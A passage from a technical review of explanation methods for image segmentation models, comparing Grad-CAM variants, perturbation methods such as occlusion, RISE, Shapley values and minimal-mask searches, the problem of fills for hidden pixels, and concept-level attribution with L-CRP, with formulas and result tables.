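| Seg-Grad-CAM | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Seg-XRes-CAM, mean of two | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Seg-XRes-CAM, maximum of two | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |

Draelos and Carin proved that the elementwise map shows exactly the locations that raised the score, but only for a classifier whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. Such a network's score is a weighted sum of activations, and the map shows its terms. A segmentation network usually has many more layers between the chosen layer and the output, so the product of gradient and activation is only a local estimate, with the same weakness in flat regions as the plain gradient.

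The evidence for the segmentation versions is mostly visual. Rheude and colleagues show that their map covers only car pixels for cars in a street scene, while Seg-Grad-CAM also highlights sky, trees and road. They found clearer differences for a wisdom tooth and a kidney tumour. They call the tighter maps more accurate, but if the network used the road to recognise the car, a map without the road would be less accurate. They mention quantitative tests as future work.

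Hasany and colleagues compared their Seg-XRes-CAM maps and Seg-Grad-CAM maps with maps from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and uses no gradients. Judged by eye on a few images, Seg-XRes-CAM agreed with RISE better than Seg-Grad-CAM did. Sakib and colleagues write that neither Seg-Grad-CAM nor Seg-XRes-CAM was validated by direct intervention. This slightly understates the testing of Seg-XRes-CAM, because for two photographs Hasany and colleagues hid everything outside the highlighted area and measured how much of the prediction survived. Maps made with maximum pooling preserved more of the prediction, but they also left more of the image visible.

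### Choosing a layer

Grad-CAM and its variants can use any convolutional layer, and the choice can change the map completely. Vinogradova and colleagues found that early layers of their U-Net produced edge-like maps. The bottleneck, where the image is smallest, was the most informative, and maps from later layers looked increasingly like the predicted mask.

The resemblance to the mask follows from the formulas. Many U-Nets end with a one-by-one convolution, which computes each pixel's logit from the activations at that pixel alone:

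z_j = Σ_k w_k A^k_j + b

If S is the sum of the logits over n target pixels, its gradient is w_k at those pixels and zero everywhere else. Seg-Grad-CAM's weight for channel k is (n/N) w_k, so its map before the ReLU is (n/N)(z − b), a rescaled copy of the logits. The elementwise map is z − b inside the target region and zero outside it, so neither map can show that the network relied on context.

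*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* applies Grad-CAM to the final decoder layer and says this ensures that the map highlights regions that contribute to the polyp's segmentation rather than background artefacts. If only a one-by-one convolution follows that layer, the map will highlight little of the background even if the network used the background to segment the polyp.

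The bottleneck avoids this problem but gives a coarse map. If a network halves the width of a 512-pixel image four times, the bottleneck is 32 cells wide and each cell covers 16 pixels. Interpolation turns the cells into smooth blobs without adding detail, so the map can't separate a narrow kerb from the road beside it. Each cell also draws on a receptive field much wider than 16 pixels, and the evidence may lie anywhere within it. Rheude and colleagues report that their method fails when the deepest grid is too small, which is common with 3D scans because limited memory forces users to shrink the input.

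A map computed at the bottleneck of a U-Net also omits what the skip connections carry, which is fine detail sent straight from the encoder to the decoder. Suppose the score is 2b + 3s, where b is a bottleneck activation and s comes through a skip connection. The map contains 2b and leaves out 3s, even if s carries the edge that determined the boundary. The gradient at the pixels includes both routes. So does relevance propagation, because the decoder receives the skipped features as extra channels and the proportional rule gives them their share of the relevance. Residual networks add a layer's input to its output, so relevance propagation needs a rule for dividing relevance between the layer and the connection that skips it. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) uses a ratio to divide it.

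Rescaling can also make a heatmap misleading. The brain tumour study computes a separate map for each block of the scan, rescales each map's values to run from 0 to 1, and combines the maps into one heatmap. A block with very little evidence for the tumour can therefore look as bright as one with a lot.

### Seg-Eigen-CAM

*Seg-Eigen-CAM* (Chung and Ying, 2025) is designed to remove the faint background highlights that gradient-based maps often contain. It multiplies each activation by the absolute value of its gradient. It then uses singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into simpler patterns, to extract the strongest pattern across all the channels. The decomposition does not determine the pattern's sign, so the method reverses the map's sign if its largest negative value exceeds its largest positive one in magnitude.

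These steps make the map tidier but change its meaning. Taking absolute values discards the difference between evidence for and against the class. The strongest pattern in the weighted activations may not be the one that affects the score most. Flipping the sign assumes that the most extreme value supports the class. In one photograph, the flip moved the highlight from the background to the person whose segmentation was being explained, which looks better but does not prove that the new sign is correct.

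Chung and Ying tested their method on 4,411 photographs with three convolutional networks. They kept only the highlighted pixels and compared the new prediction with the original. Seg-XRes-CAM had the best Dice scores overall, while Seg-Eigen-CAM scored highest on a new measure that divides Dice by the percentage of the image kept. This measure strongly favours small maps. Keeping 5% of the image for a Dice of 0.4 scores twice as high as keeping 20% for a Dice of 0.8. Chung and Ying concede that they cannot fully validate the faithfulness of their maps.

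### Transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers adapt the method, describes the extra steps. The user chooses a point in the network from which to take the tokens, discards any that do not correspond to a patch, and arranges the rest in a grid. A user who takes attention values instead must also decide how to combine the attention heads, which are parallel sets of these values. Each of these choices can change the map, so naming Grad-CAM alone does not fully describe a method.

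The grid is also less reliable than in a convolutional network. Attention mixes information between patches, so after several layers the token for a patch of road may carry information about a distant bicycle. A bright cell shows where the information was stored at that layer, which may not be where it came from. Elementwise multiplication does not solve this, because it only selects among the same tokens. According to the audit, deeper layers often lose their localised structure. Hasany and colleagues included a segmentation network with a transformer encoder among their three models, but again judged the maps by eye. Gradients at the pixels avoid mixed tokens, but Muzellec and colleagues found high-frequency noise in a vision transformer's gradients too.

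### When a click or an example is also an input

Promptable segmenters such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM) outline whatever object the user indicates with a click or a box. *Domain-Guided Prompting of the Segment Anything Model for Seismic Interpretation* (2026) writes the computation as:

mask = D(E(image), P(clicks))

E encodes the image, P encodes the clicks, and the decoder D combines the two, so the region score now depends on both inputs. A gradient map of the image holds the clicks fixed, so it explains why these pixels belong to the object the user clicked on. It does not explain why they belong to a class such as "sidewalk", because the mask only separates the indicated object from everything else.

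The image encoder's activations are the same wherever the user clicks. If Grad-CAM uses one of the encoder's layers, the click can change only the weight of each channel. Clicking on the left car or the right one could therefore produce nearly the same map. The elementwise version can produce different maps for the two clicks because it uses the gradient at each position, which depends on the click.

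A user can test how much the click itself mattered by moving it and recomputing the score over the same target region. The user can also take a gradient with respect to the click's coordinates, but it describes only tiny movements. According to *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025), even small shifts of a point can change the mask drastically. The seismic study also feeds the first mask's logits back into the decoder to refine the result. If the software treats those logits as a fixed input, the map omits the image's influence on the final mask through the first mask.

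Few-shot segmenters also take a few labelled example images that show what to look for. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) introduces AffEx, which shows which parts of the examples mattered. AffEx takes the scores the model computes when matching the new image to the examples and averages them over the target region. According to the paper, Grad-CAM is not directly applicable here because its maps follow the grid of a layer and not the example images. The paper compares AffEx with seven other attribution methods and with random maps on four models, including one built on SAM2 and one on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision transformer. Matching scores are a natural source for such a map, but they show only what the model matched, and later layers may use some matches more than others.

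## How does changing the image reveal what the model used?

A gradient describes how the region score responds to tiny changes in the image. Perturbation is a more direct method that makes a large change, such as covering a parked car, and runs the model again. If the sidewalk score falls, the model was probably using something in the covered area. Most versions don't need access to the network's internals, but they take many more model runs than a gradient, and the removed pixels have to be replaced with something.

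### Covering one patch at a time

Occlusion slides a patch of a single colour across the image and records how far the region score falls at each position. The patches usually overlap, so *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) defines a pixel's value as the average over all the patches that cover it:

M_i = (1/n_i) Σ_(P covering i) [S(x) − S(x_P)]

Here x_P is the image with patch P covered, and n_i is the number of patches that cover pixel i. If one patch lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 and another lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, a pixel under both gets (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

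Each patch position takes one model run. On a 512-by-512-pixel image, a 64-pixel patch that moves 32 pixels at a time has 15 positions in each direction, or 225 in total. Moving it 16 pixels at a time gives a finer map but takes 841 runs.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that the size and shape of the patch also affect the result. A small patch may leave enough of a car visible for the model to use, while a large one may cover both the car and the kerb. In segmentation, a patch can also cover the target region. The score then falls simply because the object has disappeared, so a user studying the context should leave the target region uncovered.

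### Random masks

RISE hides many parts of the image at once. It generates random masks, runs the model on each masked image, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those with higher scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) gives the formula:

M_i = 1/(N · E[m]) · Σ_k S(x ⊙ m_k) · m_(k,i)

N is the number of masks, m_(k,i) is 1 if mask k leaves pixel i visible and 0 if it hides it, and E[m] is the average fraction of the image that stays visible. The result is approximately the average score of the images in which pixel i was visible, so even an irrelevant pixel can have a high value, and only the differences between pixel values matter.

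For segmentation, the score can be the Dice overlap between the model's segmentations of the altered and original images. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, used this version with 2,000 masks, which took about 52 seconds per image.

RISE maps look blurry because each random mask starts as a coarse grid, but a finer grid does not necessarily help. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared grids 8, 16 and 32 cells wide on classifiers for manufacturing defects. In a deletion test, where lower is better, the maps for a small vision transformer scored 0.66 with the 8-cell grid, 0.99 with the 16-cell grid and 0.91 with the 32-cell grid. However, the study tested the two finer grids on only 50 images and the coarse one on 200. Finer grids may also need more masks for a reliable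 average, but the study did not vary the number of masks.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are patches of the image and the winnings are the region score. Imagine starting with an empty image and adding the patches one by one in a random order. A patch's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when that patch appears, taken over all possible orders. An equivalent formula sums over sets of patches, as in *Guaranteed Image Classification via Goal-oriented Joint Semantic Source and Channel Coding* (2026):

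φ_i = Σ_(A without i) [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] · [S(A ∪ {i}) − S(A)]

S(A) is the score when only the patches in A are visible, and n is the number of patches. The values add up to the full image's score minus the empty image's score.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every combination of patches, which takes 2^n model runs for n patches. Ten patches take 1,024 runs, and 20 take more than a million. KernelSHAP uses fewer runs by scoring only a sample of combinations and fitting a weighted linear formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible. LIME, an earlier method, also fits a linear formula, but it gives more weight to images closer to the original, and its results are not Shapley values.

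*Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili et al., 2026) applies KernelSHAP to a model that finds lymph nodes and the spleen in whole-body CT scans. The user selects part of the prediction, and the software works only within a box large enough to contain every voxel that could influence that part. It divides the box into units, hides some of them by replacing them with the value for air, and reruns the model. Such models process a scan in overlapping blocks, so the software stores the original result for each block and reuses it when no hidden unit touches that block.

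| Units | Combinations tried | Blocks reused | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organs | 1,000 | 32% | 1 h 2 min |
| Regular cells | 2,000 | 15% | 2 h 32 min |
| Cells split along organ boundaries | 2,000 | 30% | 2 h 3 min |

The box typically contained only about nine organs. Nine organs have 512 possible combinations, so an exact calculation would have taken about half as many runs as the sample of 1,000.

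The choice of units also affects what the map can show. Regular cells gave the best results in most of Brioso and colleagues' deletion tests, but the researchers attribute this partly to cells that overlapped the target. Hiding such a cell removes the target itself, which lowers the score sharply without revealing what else the model used. When they explained false positives instead, cells split along organ boundaries did best on the measures that adjust for differences in score range. They tested only eight scans and describe the trends as preliminary. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also found that square blocks, colour-based patches and patches that follow objects produce visibly different Shapley maps for the same image. The paper favours patches that follow objects, but these make a map look tidy even when the evidence the model used does not follow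 object boundaries.

### Grid saliency

Instead of testing masks chosen in advance, a user can search for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction. Hoyer and colleagues' grid saliency does this with a mask M, whose values run from 0 (replace the pixel) to 1 (keep it). The altered image is

x_M = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ a

where a is the fill, such as a plain grey image. The method then looks for the mask that minimises

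λ · ‖M‖₁ + (1/|R|) Σ_(j in R) max(p_j(x) − p_j(x_M), 0)

The first term is the size of the mask, measured as the sum of its values. The second is the average loss of class probability over the target region R. A pixel contributes 0.2 if its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and nothing if its probability rises. The number λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. If the size is counted in mask cells and λ is 0.01, keeping one more cell is worthwhile only if it reduces the average loss by at least 0.01.

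The context variant keeps the object intact and searches only for the surroundings it needs. It replaces the plain fill with x_R, an image that shows the object in its original position on a plain background:

x_M = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ x_R

When M is zero everywhere, the input shows only the object. If that is enough to preserve the prediction, the best mask is empty. Otherwise, the best mask restores the least context that preserves the prediction. For a rider, it might restore the bicycle and leave the buildings grey.

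The search starts with every mask value at 0.5 and improves the mask step by step using gradients, so it needs access to the model's gradients as well as its outputs. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Hoyer and colleagues used 100 steps for small synthetic images with planted shortcuts and 80 for street scenes. They kept the mask coarse, at 4 by 4 cells for the synthetic images and 16 by 32 for the street scenes, because a fine mask can form meaningless patterns that fool the network. After each step they set values below about 0.2 to zero, which removed faint specks.

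The search may not find the smallest mask. Hoyer and colleagues report that their masks usually contained more than needed and that they could often shrink the masks further without much harm to the prediction. In the street scenes, they discarded results that still lost more than 0.1 of the average probability. The method also finds only context that supports the prediction, not context that counts against it.

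For each synthetic image, Hoyer and colleagues tried five background shades, from black to white, and chose the one that best preserved the score when only the object was visible. This avoids hiding a grey object against a grey background. But it also selects the shade with which the score depends least on context, so another shade might have produced a map with more context.

### MiSuRe

MiSuRe, short for "minimally sufficient region", also searches for a small part of the image that preserves the prediction, but it can remove parts of the object. It works in two stages:

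1. Keep only the pixels in the predicted mask and make everything else black. Run the model and compute the Dice overlap with its original prediction. If the overlap is 0.9 or less, expand the visible area by a few pixels in every direction and try again.
2. Starting from that area, use 100 optimisation steps to remove whatever the model can do without. The objective penalises the size of the mask, abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and loss of Dice overlap with the original prediction.

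The first stage gives the search a sensible starting point, because the evidence for an object is often on or near it. The Dice overlap falls if the model starts to label extra pixels as part of the object, whereas grid saliency doesn't account for what happens outside the target region. The mask's resolution also differs, at 224 by 224 in MiSuRe.

Hasany and colleagues tested the method on artificial images, abdominal CT scans and photographs. In the photographs, the final mask added up to 0.22 times the area of the object and often followed the object's outline. In the CT scans, the mask added up to more than 11 times the area of the organ, perhaps because organs often resemble the tissue around them. The search took about 3.4 seconds per image. RISE preserved more of the prediction in the photographs, with a Dice of 0.88 compared with 0.81, but it kept an area 9.2 times the size of the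 object.

Two details weaken the claim that these regions are sufficient. The first stage requires a Dice score above 0.9, but after the second stage the average was only about 0.8 for the photographs and the CT scans. The size of the region also depends on the mask's resolution. For the photographs, a mask of 56 by 56 cells kept a region 1.97 times the object's area, and one of 112 by 112 kept a region 1.58 times the area. A finer mask can trace thinner outlines, but it can also more easily form the meaningless patterns that Hoyer and colleagues wanted to avoid. Hasany and colleagues also tried using features of the maps to predict whether a segmentation was correct.

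The costs of these methods are hard to compare exactly, because the reported times come from different models and computers:

| Method | Model runs per map | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One per patch position, often hundreds | Depends on the grid |
| RISE | 2,000 | 52 seconds |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^n for n patches | Impractical beyond about 20 patches |
| KernelSHAP on 3D scans | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 to 2.5 hours |
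| Grid saliency | 80 to 100, each with a backward pass | Not reported |
| MiSuRe | One per expansion, then 100 with a backward pass | 3.4 seconds |

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

These methods can disagree even when each one works perfectly. Suppose a model can recognise a sidewalk by its kerb or by a row of parked cars. The region score is 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.2 if neither is.

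Covering the kerb leaves the score at 0.9 because the cars are still visible, so occlusion gives the kerb a value of 0. The cars also get 0, because the kerb is still visible when they are covered, so the map is blank. Covering both together would have lowered the score by 0.7.

When either of two cues is enough, a search for the smallest sufficient mask keeps only one, since keeping both would make the mask larger without raising the score. If the cues are the same size, which one it keeps depends on chance details of the search. The map then shows, for example, only the kerb, and a reader can't tell from it that the cars would have worked just as well.

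In the Shapley calculation, the first cue added raises the score by 0.7, and the second adds nothing. Each cue comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.35. RISE also gives the cues equal scores. If its masks hide each part of the image half the time, each cue gets 0.9 and an irrelevant pixel gets 0.725.

Now suppose instead that the model needs both cues, so that the score is 0.9 with both and 0.2 otherwise:

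| | Covering one cue | Smallest sufficient mask | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0 for each | One of the two | 0.35 for each |
| Both cues are needed | 0.7 for each | Both | 0.35 for each |

Evidence is necessary if removing it alone lowers the score, and sufficient if the score stays high when everything else is removed. If either of two cues is enough for the model, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the model needs both, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Occlusion tests for necessity and a minimal mask tests for sufficiency. Shapley values mix the two and are the same whether the model needs one cue or both.

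Covering one cue can fail to reveal a shortcut when another cue is enough to produce the same prediction. For example, covering the parked cars may change nothing while the kerb is visible, but on a street with no kerb, the cars alone could cause the model to label a sidewalk that isn't there. Running the model with both cues, each one alone, and neither would reveal this, and it takes only four runs once the user has identified the cues.

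Researchers don't always distinguish necessary regions from sufficient ones. Hasany and colleagues call MiSuRe's result the "necessary region", although the method searches for a sufficient one. If the model can segment a train from its outline alone, the interior is not necessary. The outline may not be necessary either, because the interior alone might also have been enough.

### The fill is also a context

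The main objection to all these methods is that no pixel value represents missing content. A black patch is a black shape with sharp edges, and the model reacts to it as it does to anything else in the image. The score may therefore fall because of what the user added rather than what they removed.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows a classifier labelling a randomly masked image as a crossword puzzle, which the black squares resemble. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) named the general problem missingness bias. It found that blacking out pixels pushes classifiers towards unrelated classes and can make LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones.

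The bias can also consistently favour one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Occlusion would have marked those patches as evidence for the tumour.

The most relevant recent evidence for segmentation comes from a related task, object retrieval, in which a system looks for other pictures of the same kind of object. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) studied a system that describes each object with a list of numbers, computed by averaging the network's features inside the object's mask. They changed only the object's surroundings and kept its pixels and the averaging area the same.

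With grey surroundings, ten networks kept between 28% and 67% of their accuracy. Some of this loss reflects missing information, but the networks also reacted to the grey itself. In seven of the ten, the objects that the system now got wrong had come to resemble objects on plain backgrounds more than their own category. A third of the wrong matches were kites, which people mostly photograph against an empty sky. On average, the networks kept 20% of their accuracy for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third.

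Other fills also had problems. With blurred surroundings, the share of accuracy that two of the strongest networks kept rose by 9 to 12 percentage points. To find out why, Meivar and Avidan shuffled the surrounding pixels instead, which preserves their colours but destroys their layout. The gain disappeared, so the networks had probably used the rough shape of the scene, which blurring preserves. Pasting the objects into random real scenes also reduced accuracy for all ten networks, and for eight of them the drop was at least as large as with grey.

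The ranking of the networks by how much they depended on context was much more stable across fills, with rank correlations of 0.92 or higher. A perturbation test may therefore be more reliable for comparing two models' use of context than for measuring exactly how much one model uses it.

Retrieval is a different task from segmentation, but both rely on features that mix an object with its surroundings. The finding is a particular concern for context maps that start with the object on a plain background. If restoring the road raises the score, the model may have relied on the road, or any change from the plain background may have been enough. Putting a different real texture in the same place can test this. If the score rises just as much, the increase did not depend on the road specifically.

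### What better fills cost

One remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) introduces LILI, a version of LIME in which a neural network called LaMa paints over the hidden patches based on the rest of the image. In one photograph of a band-aid, LILI identified the band-aid as the most important patch, but LIME failed to do so with any of eight simple fills, such as black or the average colour.

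LILI's altered images were also much closer to real photographs. They scored 6.7 on a measure of the difference between two sets of images, where lower is better, compared with 30.5 for LIME's average colours. An older inpainting network scored 56.5, so inpainting is not always more realistic than a flat colour.

Realistic inpainting can also restore the evidence that the user wanted to remove. In one example, the hidden patch did not quite cover three rose hips, and LaMa used the remaining edges to paint them back in. Lindl and colleagues solved this by expanding the hidden area by a few pixels. But this could also happen in segmentation without leftover edges. If a user hides a bicycle under a rider, a good inpainting model may paint another bicycle, because riders are usually on one. The rider score would then barely change, and the map would show the bicycle as unimportant even if the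 model had used it.

Overall, LILI improved modestly on LIME. Lindl and colleagues tested how well an image classifier recognised a small crop around the highlighted patches in 100 images. LILI's average result was −1.82 and LIME's was −1.63, where lower is better. LILI was slightly less consistent across repeated runs and took about 12 seconds per map, compared with 4 for LIME. Diffusion-based inpainting models produce better pictures, but Lindl and colleagues considered them too slow for the roughly 1,000 altered images each map requires.

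Other fixes change the model. Developers can train it on images with missing patches, but this takes a lot of compute and requires access to the model's weights. With a vision transformer, they can delete the tokens for the hidden patches, so there is nothing to fill. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that deleting tokens substantially reduces the bias in classifiers, but many segmentation decoders require a complete grid of tokens and would need further changes.

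Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal, which needs less computation than retraining. They leave the model as it is and fit a linear adjustment to its logits, so that its predictions for masked images match its predictions for the originals. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining worked better for the brain scans. Because the adjustment is fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask has hidden the real evidence, it may also cancel some genuine falls in the score. The resulting map explains the adjusted model. They tested MCal on classifiers, not on segmentation models.

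### Narrowing the search

Testing fewer parts of the image also reduces computation. *XAI-CLIP* (Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) does this for MedSAM, a version of the Segment Anything Model trained on medical images. It first uses a model that links images with text to find the approximate location of the organs, then occludes only the patches that touch those areas.

| Occlusion on MedSAM | Whole image | XAI-CLIP |
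|---|---|---|
| Time on a Mac Studio | 401 s | 151 s |
| Time on a PC with an Nvidia GPU | 309 s | 94 s |
| Computation (billions of operations) | 168,780 | 146,432 |
| Dice | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| IoU | 0.496 | 0.975 |

The runs were clearly faster, by 62% on the Mac and 69% on the PC. The other savings are harder to reconcile. Alzubaidi and colleagues report that their method tests between 500 and 2,000 patches instead of about 10,000 and reduces computation by 75 to 95%, but they measured only a 13% drop in the number of operations. For RISE on the PC, their table lists an increase from 533 to 803 seconds as a 34% saving. That percentage would be correct if the two times had been swapped.

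The improvement in Dice does not show that the maps are more faithful. The paper describes this score in two ways. In one, the score compares MedSAM's original segmentation with its segmentation under occlusion. A high value would mean that covering the patches made little difference, which is not a sign that the map marked important evidence. In the other, the score measures overlap with the correct organ mask, so a method that is limited to areas near the organs would naturally do well.

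Restricting the search to the organs also prevents the map from showing evidence elsewhere. This could matter, because Alzubaidi and colleagues' own RISE maps gave the lowest values to the organs and higher values to the surrounding tissue. The researchers conclude that MedSAM relies more on context and boundaries than on the texture inside an organ. If they are right, XAI-CLIP leaves out some of the most important evidence. The locating model is also imprecise, with a Dice of 0.64 for the liver, 0.24 for the spleen and 0.16 for the pancreas, so it may exclude parts of the organs. Brioso and colleagues' box is a safer way to save time, because it leaves out only voxels that cannot affect the chosen prediction.

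## Can an explanation show what was recognised as well as where?

Attribution maps for segmentation often look like the predicted mask. Dreyer and colleagues argue that such maps add little to what the output already shows. In their example, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance back through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution, marked a whole bus, much as the mask did.

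Whether that is true depends on what the user wants to know. If someone suspects that a model uses the road to find buses, a faithful map that stays on the bus suggests that the road contributed little. The same map is uninformative if the method would have produced it whether or not the road mattered, as Grad-CAM does when only a one-by-one convolution follows the chosen layer. Some maps also look nothing like the mask, such as those for the lungs in Chrabaszcz and colleagues' chest scans.

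Even a faithful map that highlights a whole bus doesn't show what the model recognised there. The model could be relying on the wheels, the windows or the paint, and if it relies on yellow paint, it may do badly in a city with red buses. Wan and colleagues distinguish explanations that locate evidence from those that describe its meaning. To get both, researchers either separate the channels inside a trained network or build networks whose intermediate steps people can inspect.

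### One map per channel

Dreyer and colleagues' method, L-CRP, treats each channel of a convolutional layer as a concept. It has four steps:

1. Choose a class, such as bus. Give a relevance of 1 to the bus output at every pixel labelled bus, and 0 to all other outputs.
2. Pass the relevance back to a chosen layer. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions, and rank the channels by the totals.
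3. Pick one channel, set the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero, and continue back to the image. The result is a map for that channel alone.
4. Find the training images in which the channel was most relevant, crop them to the relevant part, and look for what they have in common.

The third step adds a filter to the usual propagation rule:

R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · δ_(j,c) · R_j

Here z_ij / z_j is neuron i's share of the contributions to neuron j. The filter δ_(j,c) is 1 if j belongs to the chosen channel c and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer has two channels, with relevance 6 and 2. Filtering for the first channel sends only the 6 on to the image, and filtering for the second only the 2. The two maps add up to the unfiltered map unless a connection bypasses the layer, as skip connections do in a U-Net.

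For the bus, the two most relevant channels in a late layer of DeepLabV3+, a convolutional segmentation network, corresponded to wheels and to the yellow and black of a school bus. In another photograph, a hurdle in the context contributed to the segmentation of a horse, and one relevant channel corresponded to vertical bars. The researchers supplied these names. L-CRP produces a relevance value, a map and a set of pictures for each channel, and a person decides what the pictures have in common.

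### Do the top-ranked channels matter?

To test the rankings, Dreyer and colleagues switched off channels one after another, starting with the most relevant, and measured the change in the mask's mean logit. They also did the reverse, starting with every channel in the layer off and restoring the most relevant first. They used 100 predictions and about 20 layers per model. The U-Net segmented street scenes and DeepLabV3+ everyday photographs. Higher scores are better:

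| Channels ranked by | U-Net, switching off | U-Net, restoring | DeepLabV3+, switching off | DeepLabV3+, restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.81 | 5.65 | 3.66 | 3.77 |
| Relevance, ε rule | 4.32 | 5.18 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| Relevance, γ rule | 4.90 | 5.54 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Relevance, z⁺ rule | 4.57 | 4.96 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| Highest activation | 3.03 | 3.72 | 2.10 | 2.36 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 | 3.63 | 2.11 | 2.36 |

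The ε rule is close to plain proportional sharing, the z⁺ rule passes relevance only through positive contributions, and the γ rule is a compromise between them.

Ranking by activation did worst throughout, probably because a channel can respond strongly to another object without affecting the prediction for the one being explained. However, the plain gradient did best in three of the four columns, so the results do not favour relevance propagation over simpler methods. The z⁺ rule, which Dreyer and colleagues used to measure context, gives the cleanest maps but had the lowest scores of the three rules on DeepLabV3+. The U-Net was weak, with a mean IoU of 35.1%, so its channels may not be typical.

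Even if channels are ranked faithfully, there can be many to inspect. Depending on the rule, 80% of the relevance was spread over 22 to 27% of a layer's channels in the U-Net and 34 to 43% in DeepLabV3+. In a layer of 512 channels, 22% is about 113, so showing only the top two, as in the bus example, can make a decision look much simpler than it was.

### How much of a concept lies outside the object

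With a separate map for each channel, a user can calculate how much of that channel's evidence comes from the context. The context share of channel c is

C_c = (1/n) Σ_x [Σ_(i outside object) A⁺_(c,i)(x) / Σ_i A⁺_(c,i)(x)]

where A⁺_(c,i)(x) is the positive attribution at pixel i in the channel's map for image x, and n is the number of images. The annotated mask determines what counts as outside. Suppose a wheel channel's map for a rider has positive values that add up to 10, with 8 of that on the bicycle. Its context share for that image is 0.8. Whether such a high share is a fault depends on the task.

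The share can differ between classes. Dreyer and colleagues also studied object detectors, and in one of them a channel responded to a wavy texture that appeared in blankets on beds, in birds' feathers, which are part of the object, and in the water around boats, which is context.

To check the measure, they replaced the backgrounds of objects with grey, noise or a random colour, either completely or at half strength. They then computed how much each channel's relevance changed, as a fraction of the larger of its two values. If relevance fell from 10 to 4, the background sensitivity would be 0.6. Channels with a high context share should also have a high sensitivity:

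| Model | Correlation using L-CRP maps | Correlation using activation maps |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net (segmentation) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| DeepLabV3+ (segmentation) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| YOLOv5 (detection) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv6 (detection) | 0.71 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.55 means that context share accounts for about 30% of the variation in sensitivity among the U-Net's channels. For DeepLabV3+ the figure is about 46%. L-CRP's correlation with sensitivity was only slightly higher than that of activation maps, but its values were much closer to the measured sensitivities, with a typical error of 0.17 compared with 0.40. Activation maps overestimated context because a channel can be active outside the object being explained. For example, a channel for giraffe skin is active on every giraffe in the picture.

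The check is not fully independent, because sensitivity is a change in relevance and a flaw in relevance propagation could affect both quantities. Sensitivity also does not measure whether the mask changed, so a channel can be sensitive to the background but have little effect on the segmentation.

### The frisbee and the dog

Dreyer and colleagues' most detailed example of context use concerns YOLOv6, an object detector, which draws boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. They noticed that channels for dog features were relevant to its frisbee detections. When they removed the dog from one photograph by inpainting, the detector missed the frisbee.

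Switching off three dog channels lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one, which supports the label "dog". But a 6% drop is small compared with a missed detection. Other channels may also have carried information about the dog, the inpainting may have changed something else, or the frisbee logit may already have been close to the detection threshold.

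A similar test suggests that such habits come from the training data, where 97% of surfboards appeared with a person but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. Switching off person channels reduced the surfboard score more than switching off surfboard channels reduced the person score. In some images, switching off three of the layer's 512 channels was enough to make the detector miss the surfboard.

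### Is one channel one concept?

A channel's map is easy to interpret only if the channel stands for one thing. Dreyer and colleagues made this assumption to get the finest detail, and they note that the method could also use directions, which are weighted combinations of channels. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) used directions to study a network that segments lost cargo on roads, and found that a "shadow" pattern influenced all three of the network's labels.

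There is good evidence that some channels mix concepts. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) describe units in the vision transformer DINOv2 that respond to unrelated things, such as dogs, violins and oceans. Their method traces each strong response to the units in the layer below that caused it, groups the responses by cause, and splits the unit into subunits that add up to the original, so the network's output stays the same. The images behind the strongest responses scored higher for similarity in the subunits (64.9) than in the original units (36.2). The researchers caution that such scores may not capture whether a unit represents a single human concept.

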